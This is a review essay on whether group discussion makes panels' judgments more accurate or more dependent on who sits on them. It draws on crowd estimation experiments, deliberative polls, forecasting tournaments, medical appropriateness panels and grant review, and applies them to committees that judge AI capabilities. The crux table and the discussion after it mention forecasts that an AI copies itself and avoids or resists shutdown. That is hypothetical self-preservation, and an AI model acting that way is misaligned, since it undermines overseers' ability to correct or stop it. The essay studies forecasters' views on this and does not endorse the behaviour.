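In the decentralized networks, the mean improved because people who were further from the truth tended to revise more, which gave better-informed members extra influence without anyone having to identify them. Becker's result therefore depends on people having some sense of how much they know. It may also depend on how their first estimates are distributed. Almaatouq and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four datasets covering 2,885 people and found that whether influence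 helped depended on this distribution as well as on network structure.

### A crowd of small groups

*Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates* (Navajas, Niella and colleagues, 2017) addresses both how discussion affects accuracy and how much a group's answer depends on who is in the group. The experiment took place at a public event with an audience of 5,180. People first wrote down answers to eight questions, including the height of the Eiffel Tower. They then formed groups of five according to a code on their answer sheets and discussed four of the questions, with one minute to reach a consensus on each. Finally, everyone answered all eight questions again alone.

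The average of four groups' consensus answers had about half the error of the average of 1,400 people's first estimates. A second try could not explain the improvement, because answers to the four undiscussed questions hardly got better. Averaging could not explain it either, because the real groups did better than all seven simple rules that Navajas and colleagues simulated. These were rules a group might have followed, such as taking the median or relying on the most confident member. In a laboratory repetition with 100 people, participants said that sharing arguments had contributed most to their consensus, usually followed by deferring to whoever sounded most confident.

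The variance within groups fell after discussion, and the variance between groups rose. Nobody had sorted these groups by opinion, so the variance between them is panel dependence in the strict sense. Discussion made judgments on factual questions more dependent on the panel, and it also improved accuracy in the same experiment.

Group estimates can go wrong in two ways. Groups may share a bias, such as a tendency to guess too low, and their estimates may scatter around their common average. Discussion reduced the bias and increased the scatter. The typical error of an average over *m* groups is the square root of bias² + (between-group variance)/*m*.

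| | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Bias shared by all groups | 10 | 5 |
| Standard deviation between groups | 10 | 13 |
| Typical error of one group | 14.1 | 13.9 |
| Typical error of four groups averaged | 11.2 | 8.2 |
| Typical error of very many groups averaged | 10.0 | 5.0 |

One group gains almost nothing from talking, because the extra scatter cancels the reduction in bias. Four groups together do better than an unlimited number of people who never spoke. The real data followed this pattern. One group's consensus was no better than the average of five independent first estimates, and two groups did no better than ten people, but three groups did better than fifteen people.

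Most of the benefit of discussion in this experiment came from averaging across groups, which an organisation that convenes a single panel cannot do. The private answers people gave after the discussion were also more useful than the consensus. The average of five of these answers, each from a different group, had a smaller error than the average of all the first estimates in the auditorium.

### Deliberative polls

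Organisers of deliberative polls try to avoid the conditions that produced the Colorado result. They recruit a cross-section of the public, hand out a briefing with the arguments for and against each proposal, and assign people at random to small moderated groups. The groups also put questions to experts. Participants fill in the same survey before and after deliberating.

Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Polarization*, analysed two online polls run with Meta. The first, in 2022, covered harm and safety in virtual worlds and had 6,342 respondents in 32 countries. The second, in 2023, covered policy on generative AI and had 1,529 respondents. Groups usually had 5 to 12 members, and software gave each speaker up to 45 seconds before passing to the next in the queue. A randomly chosen control group answered the two surveys but did not take part in the discussions.

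The control group's opinions converged slightly between the surveys, so people may move closer together without any discussion. Among those who deliberated, opinions converged on some questions and spread out on others. A 2023 review of eighty papers, which Goyal and colleagues cite, found similarly mixed results, with about as many papers reporting an increase in polarization after deliberation as a decrease.

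The paper introduces a measure called opinion mixing, which describes how far discussion changes people's order on a question from most opposed to most in favour. It uses Kendall's tau, which compares the order of every pair of respondents before and after discussion. Tau is the share of pairs that kept their order minus the share that swapped, so if three quarters kept it, tau is 0.5. If everyone moves towards the middle without changing places, tau stays at 1. Deliberation lowered tau, compared with the control group, on 97 percent of the questions in the first poll and 93 percent in the second.

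Goyal and colleagues think this suggests that people were reconsidering their views instead of conforming. They may well be right, but panel effects would also change how people rank relative to one another. If two rooms start with the same mix of opinions and one settles around 7 while the other settles around 3, many people in the first room will overtake people in the second. Tau would fall even if everyone had only conformed to their own room. Separating these explanations would require comparing the rooms.

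A third poll, held with American colleges in 2021, comes closer to doing this. *The law of group polarization revisited* (2026) describes a worry among critics of citizen forums that an imbalance in the arguments available to a group will predictably push it towards an extreme. The college poll had 617 participants in 116 groups, and a language model classified 6,232 of their statements by whether they supported a proposal, gave reasons for the position and contained anything new. Groups that heard more support for a proposal moved further towards it, even after adjustment for their initial opinions. The link was only a little weaker for people who had not spoken on the subject.

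All the rooms in a session had the same agenda and received balanced briefings before they began. The direction in which a room's opinions moved was still associated with what its members happened to say, as one would expect from a panel effect. The association was stronger where speakers gave good reasons, which is reassuring. It was no stronger where they said something new, which fits poorly with the theory that people polarize because they hear unfamiliar arguments, and better with Brauer and colleagues' finding about repetition. These are correlations, however, and something else about a room could have influenced both what people said and how their opinions changed.

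### Why the results differ

Discussion improved accuracy most clearly when the question had an answer that members could partly check as they talked. If someone remembers that the Eiffel Tower is about as tall as an eighty-storey building, the rest of the group can see that this is a better basis for an estimate than their own guesses. A jury has no similar way to check that $2 million is the right punishment. Questions about dangerous AI capabilities are somewhere in between. Whether a model would help a novice make a weapon is a matter of fact, but nobody in the room can look it up, and a confident wrong argument may go uncorrected for the whole meeting. The panel can still check some steps in the argument, such as whether the model's instructions contain errors.

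The mix of opinions in the group has a large effect too. *Depolarization of attitudes in groups* reports two experiments in which 455 undergraduates discussed issues in groups split evenly between two sides. The two sides moved strongly towards each other, and this movement was much larger than the usual polarization in the same experiments. Evenly split groups that meet in the middle will also end up close to one another, so balanced membership should reduce the spread between panels as well as within them, though the judgment they converge on could still be wrong.

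Recent work also suggests that a panel's membership matters, though its results favour voting over discussion. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people to judge scientific claims after reading a debate between two AI systems. Among the procedures that combined several judges, a weighted vote gave the best results for people, whose accuracy rose from 46 to 65 percent. The study also used language models as judges. When the judges in a deliberating panel were alike, those in a correct minority abandoned their answer more often than those in a mistaken minority adopted the right one. The reverse was true in diverse panels.

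Equal influence helped in the network experiment, and the speaking queue in the deliberative polls serves a similar purpose. The case for equal influence is weaker than the case for mixed membership, because deferring to a well-informed member can help. But if influence follows seniority or fluency, the panel's answer depends on who happens to be senior or fluent.

Balanced material probably makes panels more alike by ensuring that none of them misses a major argument. But participants in the polls received a briefing, a moderator, a random mix of colleagues and a session with experts, while the control group received none of these, so we can't tell how much the briefing contributed. Any comparison between studies has the same problem. The Zurich and Pennsylvania studies differed not only in whether people could exchange reasons, but also in their questions, payment rules and group sizes.

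### From volunteers to experts

Nearly all these participants were students or members of the public, and many spent about a minute on each question. Some of the results don't depend on who took part. Biologists who converge on a wrong average will look just as certain as students who do, and averaging across panels reduces scatter regardless of how much the panelists know. It is much harder to say how large the effects would be among experts.

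Expertise should help in some respects. Specialists are better at recognising bad arguments, and Lorenz and colleagues found that seeing other people's estimates did less damage on easier questions and among people who were more confident in their answers. But a panel assessing a new AI model faces questions that are hard for all its members, who also know each other's reputations. The Zurich experiment used cubicles to exclude authority, persuasion and group pressure, so the influence there was milder than in a real meeting.

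The short tasks could overstate or understate how much day-long panels would differ. Groups with one minute hear only a few of the available arguments, so they may differ more than panels that have a whole day. But longer meetings also leave more time for repetition, which could increase the differences.

Some evidence comes from professionals making real decisions. Panels of three judges hear cases in the American federal courts of appeals, and David Schkade and Cass Sunstein observed in 2003 that Republican appointees voted far more conservatively when sitting with two other Republican appointees than when at least one colleague was a Democratic appointee. Democratic appointees likewise voted more liberally when sitting only with other Democratic appointees. The judges' votes varied with the makeup of the panel even though they were experienced lawyers who had written arguments from both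 sides, plenty of time and high stakes. However, the law leaves room for political values, and a question about a model's abilities may not.

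## Forecasting teams and tournaments

Forecasters eventually learn whether they were right. Researchers can therefore give people questions whose answers nobody can look up yet, let some people deliberate, and score everyone once the answers are known.

### Forecasting alone and in teams

In 2011 IARPA, a research agency of the American intelligence services, began a tournament in which five university-based groups competed to predict world events. The Good Judgment Project, which produced the best forecasts in both of the first two years, also ran an experiment on its volunteers, described in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014). The project randomly assigned people to work alone, to work alone but see the distribution of other people's forecasts, or to join online teams of up to 25 members (15 in the second year),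 where they could exchange evidence and reasons. Everyone, including team members, entered an individual forecast.

One question was whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office as Italy's prime minister before 2012. Questions stayed open for 102 days on average, and forecasters could revise their answers as often as they liked. The project graded forecasts with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the forecast probabilities and what happened. A perfect forecast scores 0, a constant forecast of 50 percent on a yes-or-no question scores 0.5, and complete certainty in the wrong answer scores 2.

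| Average Brier score (lower is better) | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1, alone | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| Year 1, alone but seeing others' forecasts | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| Year 1, in teams | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| Year 2, alone | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Year 2, in teams | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Year 2, teams of the best forecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

Every row except the last shows scores for people with no training in probability. The second-year difference in the final week, 0.26 against 0.16, is roughly the difference between giving the correct answer 64 percent and giving it 72 percent. Seeing other people's numbers helped a little, but exchanging reasons helped much more, which is consistent with Gürçay and colleagues' experiment.

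Mellers and colleagues attribute the gain to team members gathering and sharing news, discussing what it meant and encouraging one another. Members also revised their forecasts slightly more often, but this did not account for their advantage. The project had taught them how to explain forecasts and criticise them constructively, so the experiment tested teamwork and these lessons together.

These scores describe individual members. *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds*, a later paper from the project, offers some evidence about pooled answers. Prices in a prediction market, where people bet on outcomes, were more accurate than a simple average of forecasts. Team forecasts beat the market after researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, and adjusted the result for systematic over- or underconfidence. Penn Today's *Penn Scientists Show Prediction Polls Can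 Outdo Prediction Markets* reports that this combination of teams and statistics gave the most accurate predictions. But it drew on many teams and a record of past accuracy, and a developer that convenes one panel on a new AI model usually has neither.

### Why some teams did better

After the first year, the project invited its most accurate 2 percent of forecasters, whom it called superforecasters, to work in teams of twelve. Horowitz, Stewart and colleagues (2018), in *What Makes Foreign Policy Teams Tick*, analysed the second and third years and found that ordinary teams did only slightly better than individuals, while superforecaster teams did far better than both.

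To check whether the teams' accuracy came from more than individual talent, the researchers compared forecasters who had just qualified for an invitation to join a team with forecasters who had just missed one. The two groups were almost equally skilled in the first year. In the second, the invitation improved accuracy by about a quarter of a standard deviation. This is good evidence that joining such a team helped, though the invitation also brought better colleagues, training and a prestigious title.

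Commenting was also less evenly shared in ordinary teams than in superforecaster teams. The busiest member of an ordinary team wrote at least eight times as many comments as the average member on around half of the questions. In a team of twelve, that is at least two thirds of the comments. The busiest member of a superforecaster team typically wrote three to six times the average. Teams in which more members commented were more accurate, but this may be because keen forecasters both commented more and were better informed. If one person supplies most of the arguments, the team's answer is likely to depend on who that person is.

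Some superforecasters wrote that they were following a teammate's judgment. Horowitz and colleagues found that comments that mentioned teammates were associated with greater accuracy when they also contained the writer's own analysis.

The project's teams had several protections that a safety committee may lack. Most members used pseudonyms, nobody appointed a leader, and members could disagree with their team without blocking a decision. They could also see one another's scores, so they could give more weight to the more accurate forecasters. A committee judging whether an AI model could help a terrorist gets no such feedback, and its members know who is senior.

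### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Forecasters get even less feedback on questions about the year 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies prediction, put such questions to superforecasters and experts from June to October 2022. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes the tournament, in which 170 people, about half from each group, debated 59 questions on long-run dangers to humanity. Participants first forecast alone, then joined online teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. The organisers later merged each superforecaster team with an expert team, and after another round of debate everyone submitted individual forecasts again.

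*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that experts and superforecasters did not materially change each other's views, despite four months of discussion and incentives to share good arguments. The organisers had expected deliberation to change people's forecasts, as they wrote in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*. The median AI expert put the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2100 at 12 percent and of extinction at 3 percent. The median superforecaster put them at 2.13 and 0.38 percent.

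By Aumann's reasoning, the two groups must have begun with different assumptions or given little weight to each other's opinions. A balanced mix of members evidently isn't enough to bring people together on every question, although the undergraduates in the depolarization experiments did move strongly towards the other side.

These medians pool all the teams of each kind, so they don't show how far one team of superforecasters differed from another. Individual superforecasters differed widely. A reader commenting on *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* points out that the median superforecaster put the chance of AI-caused extinction by 2030 at one in a million, while the highest estimate was 10 percent.

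With opinions this varied, teams' estimates would differ even if their members never spoke to each other. If individual estimates typically differ from the centre by a factor of ten, the geometric mean of ten randomly chosen people's estimates would typically be off by a factor of two, and two such teams would typically differ by a factor of almost three. To show that deliberation had changed the spread between teams, their results would have to differ by more or less than this.

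### An adversarial collaboration on AI risk

Some readers of the tournament's results suspected that the participants had not engaged enough with the subject. Participants had dozens of other questions to answer, and one complained that discussion in the teams had dwindled. The Institute therefore ran a smaller, more intensive project in April and May 2023. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the project as an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents must show that they can state each other's views fairly and must look for evidence that would change their minds.

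The Institute recruited 11 "sceptics" from the tournament who had put the chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100 below 1 percent. Nine of them were superforecasters. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the field. The organisers expected them to put the chance of existential catastrophe above 10 percent. The organisers defined existential catastrophe as extinction or a collapse from which humanity does not recover.

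For eight weeks the participants read, argued on a forum and held one-to-one video calls, usually moderated, with people from the other side. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. By the end, each side could summarise the other's best arguments much as the other side did.

The sceptics' median estimate of the probability of existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, while the concerned group's fell from 25 to 20 percent. Little of this small change came from the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them cited how governments and the public responded to AI after the release of GPT-4. At the end, the highest estimate among the sceptics was 2 percent and the lowest in the concerned group was 2.4 percent, so the two groups did not overlap.

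Participants also looked for "cruxes", questions with answers by 2030 that would change their estimates of the long-run risk. They and the organisers came up with about 250 ideas and made forecasts on the most promising. The table gives each group's median estimate of the chance that an event happens by 2030, followed by its median estimates of the chance of existential catastrophe if the event happens and if it doesn't.

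| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance of event | Concerned: catastrophe if yes / if no | Sceptics: chance of event | Sceptics: catastrophe if yes / if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An evaluator such as METR finds that AI can copy itself and avoid shutdown | 25% | 25% / 22.8% | 1% | 1% / 0.10% |
| Respected alignment researchers change their minds about AI risk | 20% | 6% / 32.4% | 3% | 0.10% / 0.10% |
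| Superforecasters change their minds about AI risk | 30% | 28% / 16.7% | 5% | 1% / 0.02% |
| AI passes a test of coding ability | 65% | 25% / 16% | 70% | 0.12% / 0.12% |

The question about an evaluator's finding was the best one for narrowing the disagreement. The median pair of one sceptic and one concerned participant disagreed by 22.7 percentage points, and they could expect that gap to shrink to 21.48 points, or by about 5 percent, once they knew the answer.

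Part of the reason is that someone who puts a risk at 0.1 percent cannot consistently expect more than a 10 percent chance of learning something that would raise it to 1 percent. Sceptics could still change their minds considerably if an unlikely event happened. The evaluator's finding would raise their median estimate tenfold, but only to 1 percent, compared with 25 percent for the concerned group.

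The two groups largely agreed about ordinary abilities, as the coding question shows, but disagreed about which dangerous behaviours would appear and what those behaviours would mean. Rosenberg and colleagues note that a question such as whether an AI will resist being shut down is open to interpretation. A worried participant may imagine a system defying a powerful government, while a sceptic imagines something harmless that technically meets the definition. Capability thresholds are similarly open to interpretation by the panels that apply them.

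These answers reflected deeper disagreements. Both groups thought it very likely that AI would outperform humans at almost all economically relevant mental work by 2100. But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. Sceptics reasoned that the world usually changes slowly, and distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. Concerned participants reasoned from what happened to other large animals when humans arrived. When the question covered a thousand years and a wider set of bad outcomes, the concerned group estimated the risk at 40 percent and the sceptics at 30 percent.

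### Committees drawn from one side

If a developer had recruited its committee from only one side, that choice would have determined the committee's answer to this question in advance. Eight weeks of well-organised argument with opponents barely changed the participants' views, and a one-sided committee would not have heard from opponents at all. Its members could be thoughtful and well informed, and agree closely after a long discussion, while a committee drawn from the other side put the risk a hundred times higher or lower.

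Random selection from both sides would only partly solve this. Suppose an organiser draws committees of five at random from the 22 participants and takes the median of each committee's final estimates. The two groups' estimates do not overlap, so the median always comes from the side with three or more seats. Two such committees would have opposite majorities about half the time. Averaging the estimates makes the majority matter less. With typical members, a committee of three concerned participants and two sceptics would average about 14 percent, and one with the opposite majority about 10 percent. A committee of only concerned participants would average 24 percent, and one of only sceptics 0.5 percent.

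The organisers chose these people because they disagreed, so the gap between them is larger than one should expect between two ordinary panels. The question was also much broader than whether a particular model has a particular ability. People who give different probabilities can still favour the same decision. One sceptic thought that a 1 percent chance of AI killing 60 percent of humanity called for the same policy response as a 25 percent chance, because both were far too high. A developer with a fixed numerical threshold between the two would treat them differently.

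One of the concerned group's most informative questions was whether alignment researchers would change their minds, and the sceptics' most informative question was whether superforecasters would. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants probably saw such a change as a sign of important new evidence. That is reasonable, but it means each side looked mainly to people it already trusted. Members of a committee drawn from one side may treat each other's unchanged opinions as a reason not to change their own.

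### Groups that agree and are wrong

Past accuracy has not yet shown which of the two sides to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* scored forecasts on 38 questions from the 2022 tournament that had since been resolved. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant, and participants' short-run accuracy was unrelated to their beliefs about long-run risk. Superforecasters and experts both easily beat educated members of the public, but as individuals neither group beat simple rules that assumed no change or extended the current trend. Their median forecasts were more accurate than their individual ones.

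On AI, the two groups sometimes erred in the same direction. In 2022, superforecasters predicted that an AI would first win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, in 2035, and experts predicted 2030. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. Both forecasts were too late, so the five-year gap between them was a poor measure of the uncertainty.

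*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared 18 months of AI forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, while leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it. Superforecasters' good general record was therefore a poor reason to prefer them to specialists on this subject.

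Several of these forecasts came from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a survey that the Institute repeats every few months. Its members include AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*. Todd joined in August 2025 and predicted that AI would solve 23 percent of a set of difficult programming problems by the end of 2026. That was well above the average forecast of the experts, the superforecasters and the public, but AI had already reached 53 percent by the end of 2025. On FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, Todd predicted 32 percent by the end of 2026, which was again more optimistic than most, and AI had reached 94 percent by September.

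The error was much larger in a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers. Their median estimate for when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. OpenAI announced a solution to a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems, according to Todd, who had put the chance of such a breakthrough by the end of 2027 at 7 percent.

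A single surprise proves little about the quality of a forecast, because unlikely events sometimes happen. One of the Good Judgment Project's questions was whether a confrontation involving government forces would kill a civilian in the South or East China Sea by the end of 2011. Most forecasters thought it unlikely, but in December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death, and the question resolved as yes. Trained teams scored 1.44, worse than the 1.31 of untrained people working alone. Those scores correspond to steady forecasts of about 15 and 19 percent.

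Repeated misses in the same direction are harder to attribute to bad luck, though they may come from one mistake. Todd explains that in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last. This was a big reason Todd's own early forecasts were too low, since they often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. If most people on a panel make the same assumption about the trend, their errors on mathematics, programming and revenue will be in the same direction, and other panels that share the assumption will repeat them.

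Todd's comparison may exaggerate the pattern. By October 2026, AI had already passed some forecasts for the end of the year, showing that they were too low, but forecasts that were too high at that point could still come true. Most forecasters were also right not to expect large effects on employment or economic output by then. An earlier analysis published by Open Philanthropy found that people on the forecasting site Metaculus underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power and research publications.

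Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports more favourable results. The median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40 percent, and the result was 40.7. Forecasts for software engineering and computer use were also fairly close. But the median forecast for Cybench, which tests AI on hacking exercises, was 20 percentage points too low. Of these benchmarks, Cybench is the closest to a test of a dangerous capability.

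## The same cases put to several panels in medicine and grant review

Researchers in medicine and science have directly measured how much judgments depend on the panel, by giving the same cases to several panels that had no contact with each other. The panel members were specialists doing a version of their normal work. There were usually no known correct answers to check their judgments against, so this research is better evidence about whether judgments replicate than about whether they are right.

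### How doctors rate a procedure

In the 1980s, researchers at the RAND Corporation and the University of California, Los Angeles wanted to know how many patients were having procedures they didn't need, and how many were going without ones they did. They couldn't learn this from clinical trials, because many procedures had no good trials and existing trials rarely covered the variety of patients doctors see. They therefore developed the RAND/UCLA appropriateness method, which combines published evidence with expert judgment. Under this method, a procedure is appropriate if its expected health benefits exceed its expected harms by enough to make it worth doing, regardless of cost.

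*The RAND/UCLA Appropriateness Method User's Manual* (Fitch, Bernstein and colleagues, 2001) sets out the steps of the method. The organisers review the literature and write a long list of clinical scenarios. One describes a patient who has severe chest pain despite the best drugs, has disease in two heart arteries and could have surgery at low to moderate risk. A panel, traditionally of nine doctors, receives the review, the scenarios and a definition of every term. Working alone at home, each member rates the procedure for each scenario from 1, where the harms greatly outweigh the benefits, to 9, where the benefits greatly outweigh the harms.

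The panel then meets for a day or two. Members see how everyone's ratings were distributed, discuss the scenarios on which they differed and rate each one again individually. The moderator tries to clear up misunderstandings but does not push for consensus. The panel classes the procedure as inappropriate for a scenario if the median final rating is 1 to 3, uncertain if it is 4 to 6, and appropriate if it is 7 to 9. If members disagree strongly, the result is "uncertain" whatever the median. Some panels also decide when a procedure is necessary, which means doctors must offer it.

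In this method, panelists rate cases privately, using shared definitions and a common review of the evidence. Any disagreement between panels therefore remains despite a fairly careful procedure.

### Three panels for each operation

Shekelle, Kahan and colleagues (1998), in *The Reproducibility of a Method to Identify the Overuse and Underuse*, tested the method on hysterectomy and on coronary revascularization, which restores blood flow to the heart through bypass surgery or by widening the arteries with a balloon. For each procedure, they formed three nine-member panels from experts nominated by medical societies, drawing at random within each specialty so that all the panels had the same mix. According to Shekelle (2008), in *Appropriateness criteria*, each heart panel had three cardiac surgeons, three cardiologists who perform balloon procedures, one cardiologist who does not and two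 primary care doctors. The panels had different moderators but read the same literature and rated the same scenarios.

| Judgment | Agreement among the three panels | Three-way kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Revascularization is inappropriate (overuse) | 94–96% | 0.52 |
| Hysterectomy is inappropriate (overuse) | 70–88% | 0.51 |
| Revascularization is necessary (underuse if not offered) | 92–93% | 0.83 |

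The heart panels agreed about overuse much more often than the hysterectomy panels did, but their kappa was almost the same. If kappa and the agreement rates describe the same set of ratings, chance alone would have produced about 90 percent agreement among the heart panels and about 54 percent among the hysterectomy panels. The heart panels' kappa for necessary procedures is more impressive, because chance would have produced only about 55 percent agreement there.

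The researchers then applied each panel's criteria to the records of real patients. Depending on the panel, the share of procedures that counted as inappropriate varied by 100 percent, which is the difference between 4 percent and 8 percent. The share that counted as necessary varied by 20 percent. Shekelle and colleagues concluded that the criteria could help compare groups of patients but should not, by themselves, determine an individual's care.

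Three panels also allow an estimate of how often a single panel errs. Nobody had a list of the truly inappropriate operations, so *Sensitivity and specificity of the RAND/UCLA Appropriateness Method* (Shekelle, 2001) estimated error rates statistically from the three-way replication. A heart panel would identify 68 percent of truly inappropriate revascularizations and correctly pass 99 percent of the others. If the panels' errors are independent, two panels would disagree about 44 percent of the truly inappropriate operations but only 2 percent of the rest. When judging necessity, a panel would identify 94 percent of truly necessary operations and correctly classify 97 percent of the others, so two panels would disagree about only 11 percent and 6 percent of them, respectively. This method cannot detect a mistake that all three panels share, because it treats what the panels tend to agree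 on as the truth.

Patient outcomes are a more independent check. In the 2008 editorial, Shekelle describes a study in which Richard Kravitz and colleagues followed 671 patients for whom the criteria favoured revascularization. Within a year, 16.7 percent of those who received only drugs had died, compared with 9.7 percent of those who had bypass surgery. The balloon procedure did not extend the lives of patients for whom the criteria favoured it.

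Hemingway and colleagues had two panels judge independently who should have an angiogram, an X-ray of the heart's arteries. The panels' agreement beyond chance, measured by kappa, was 0.58. By one panel's ratings, 57 percent of the patients who should have had an angiogram did not get one; by the other's, 71 percent did not. Among patients for whom the ratings favoured an angiogram, those who did not get one had about 2.6 times the rate of later heart trouble, including deaths and emergency admissions. Doctors may have withheld procedures from patients who were already frailer, so these comparisons do not prove that the ratings were right. They do suggest that a panel's judgments can contain useful information even when another panel would set a different threshold.

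A kappa of about 0.5 is also ordinary in cardiology. Shekelle gives 0.53 for doctors interpreting the same angiogram.

### Which specialists sit on the panel

Shekelle and colleagues kept the mix of specialties constant. *Reproducibility of measures of overuse of cataract surgery by three physician panels* (1999) compared panels with different mixes. One panel had only ophthalmologists. The other two had several specialties, and one of these met in person while the other worked by mail. All three rated 2,894 scenarios. The researchers then matched 1,020 real operations to the scenarios that fitted them best.

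| Panel | Operations rated appropriate | Uncertain | Inappropriate | Scenarios rated inappropriate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ophthalmologists | 92% | 8% | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| Several specialties, in person | 92% | 7% | 1.9% | 6.6% |
| Several specialties, by mail | 70% | 26% | 3.5% | 7.3% |

The ophthalmologists and the mixed panel that met in person gave similar results for the real operations, but on the full list of scenarios the mixed panel found surgery inappropriate about sixteen times as often. The disagreement had little effect on the results for real patients because surgeons seldom performed the operations in dispute. All 1,020 operations fell within 259 of the 2,894 scenarios. The overall weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that can count near misses as partial agreement, was 0.53.

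Two evaluators of AI models could be in the same position. If every model they have reviewed was clearly below a threshold, their past agreement is weak evidence that they will agree about a model close to it.

The ophthalmologists may have rated cataract surgery more favourably because they perform it. Bernstein, Lazaro and colleagues (2001), in *Effect of Specialty and Nationality on Panel Judgments*, found the same tendency within a single panel of 13 surgeons and cardiologists from five European countries. On the nine-point scale, surgeons rated balloon procedures 0.64 to 1.22 points lower than cardiologists did, depending on the patient's condition, and rated bypass surgery 0.59 to 0.69 points higher. A one-point difference can matter because a median of 6 means "uncertain" and 7 means "appropriate". Nationality made less difference, although the Spanish members rated balloon procedures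 higher than average for three of the four conditions.

Experts who sit on panels may hold views typical of their profession. Ayanian, Landrum and Normand (1998) surveyed practising doctors about angiograms after a heart attack, and for most kinds of patient the doctors agreed with an expert panel. Doctors in New York and those working for health maintenance organisations, which provide care for a fixed fee, rated the procedure lower than others did. A panel balanced by specialty may therefore still be unbalanced by region or employer.

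### Four panels and 25 grant applications

Pier, Raclaw and colleagues (2017), in *‘Your comments are meaner than your score’*, measured how much panels' scores differed from one another before and after discussion. They recruited 42 scientists who had reviewed grant applications for the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and formed four panels of 8 to 12 members. Three panels met in person and one met by video. Their cases came from a shared pool of 25 real applications for cancer research, with the applicants' names removed.

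The panels followed NIH rules. Three members reviewed each application in advance and scored it from 1 (best) to 9. Each panel then discussed only the half of its applications with the best average scores, for about 15 minutes each. After the discussion, the three reviewers announced their final scores and everyone else scored privately. The final panel score was the average of all members' scores multiplied by 10. Of the 37 members who answered a survey, 78 percent rated the meeting very similar or identical to a real one.

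| Krippendorff's alpha | Reviewers, before discussion | Reviewers, after discussion | Whole panel, after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within panels | 0.090 | 0.553 | 0.665 |
| Between panels | 0.231 | 0.095 | −0.052 |

Members of the same panel hardly agreed before discussion but agreed a good deal after it. Agreement between panels was low at the start and slightly below chance by the end. For the 12 applications that at least two panels discussed, the gap between the most and least favourable panel averages widened from 0.71 to 1.31 points (p = 0.051), although Pier and colleagues had predicted that it would shrink.

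One application, under the pseudonym Abel, had preliminary averages of 2.0, 2.7 and 3.3 in the three panels that discussed it, and final scores of 20, 29 and 50. One panel ranked it best of the 11 applications discussed there, and another ranked it worst of 11. The fourth panel did not discuss it because the reviewers there gave it a preliminary average of 3.7, which was not good enough to qualify.

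Some of the agreement within panels came from the rules. Members who had not reviewed an application were expected to score within the range its three reviewers had just announced, or to tell the panel if they scored outside it, so they had little room to differ once the reviewers converged. But the reviewers themselves also converged strongly.

### How a panel decides what a score means

Pier and colleagues videotaped the meetings and looked for what they call score calibration talk, in which members discuss how to use the scale. They counted 71 instances, lasting about half an hour in total. Members explained their own scores in 56 of them and challenged a colleague's score in the other 15, as in the remark that gave the paper its title.

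An application called Molloy started with a preliminary average of 3.0 in two different panels, but finished with a panel score of 50 in one and 30 in the other (lower scores are better). In the first panel, all three reviewers had settled on a 4 when the chair said that the panel had raised serious concerns and that 4 was a very good score. Another member agreed, one reviewer changed to a 5, and the other two followed at once. The chair's remark added no new fact about the research, but it changed what the reviewers thought a 4 should mean.

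*Studying NIH Grant Peer Review* (Carnes and Pier, 2017), a set of slides for the NIH, illustrates the problem with a temperature of 41 degrees Fahrenheit (5 degrees Celsius), which is warm in Wisconsin and cold in Florida. Two panels can likewise agree about what an AI model did in a test but disagree about whether that amounts to "significant" help for an attacker.

Panels whose members challenged one another more often also changed their scores more often, with a correlation of 0.98. The correlation between how often members explained their own scores and how often scores changed was only 0.11. These figures come from eight data points, two for each meeting, and Pier and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from them. A panel with more to argue about might well have both more challenges and more changes.

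The panel with the most challenges became noticeably severe. Its preliminary scores were on average the most favourable of the four panels, but its final scores averaged 38, compared with about 32 in each of the others. It gave the worst score to seven of the ten applications it shared with at least one other panel. An organiser could correct for a difference in severity by adjusting all of a panel's scores, but that would not help with Abel, to which this panel gave the best score of all.

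### Did discussion push the panels apart?

The convergence within panels is well supported, but the evidence that discussion widened the gap between panels is much weaker because of how applications were included in the comparison.

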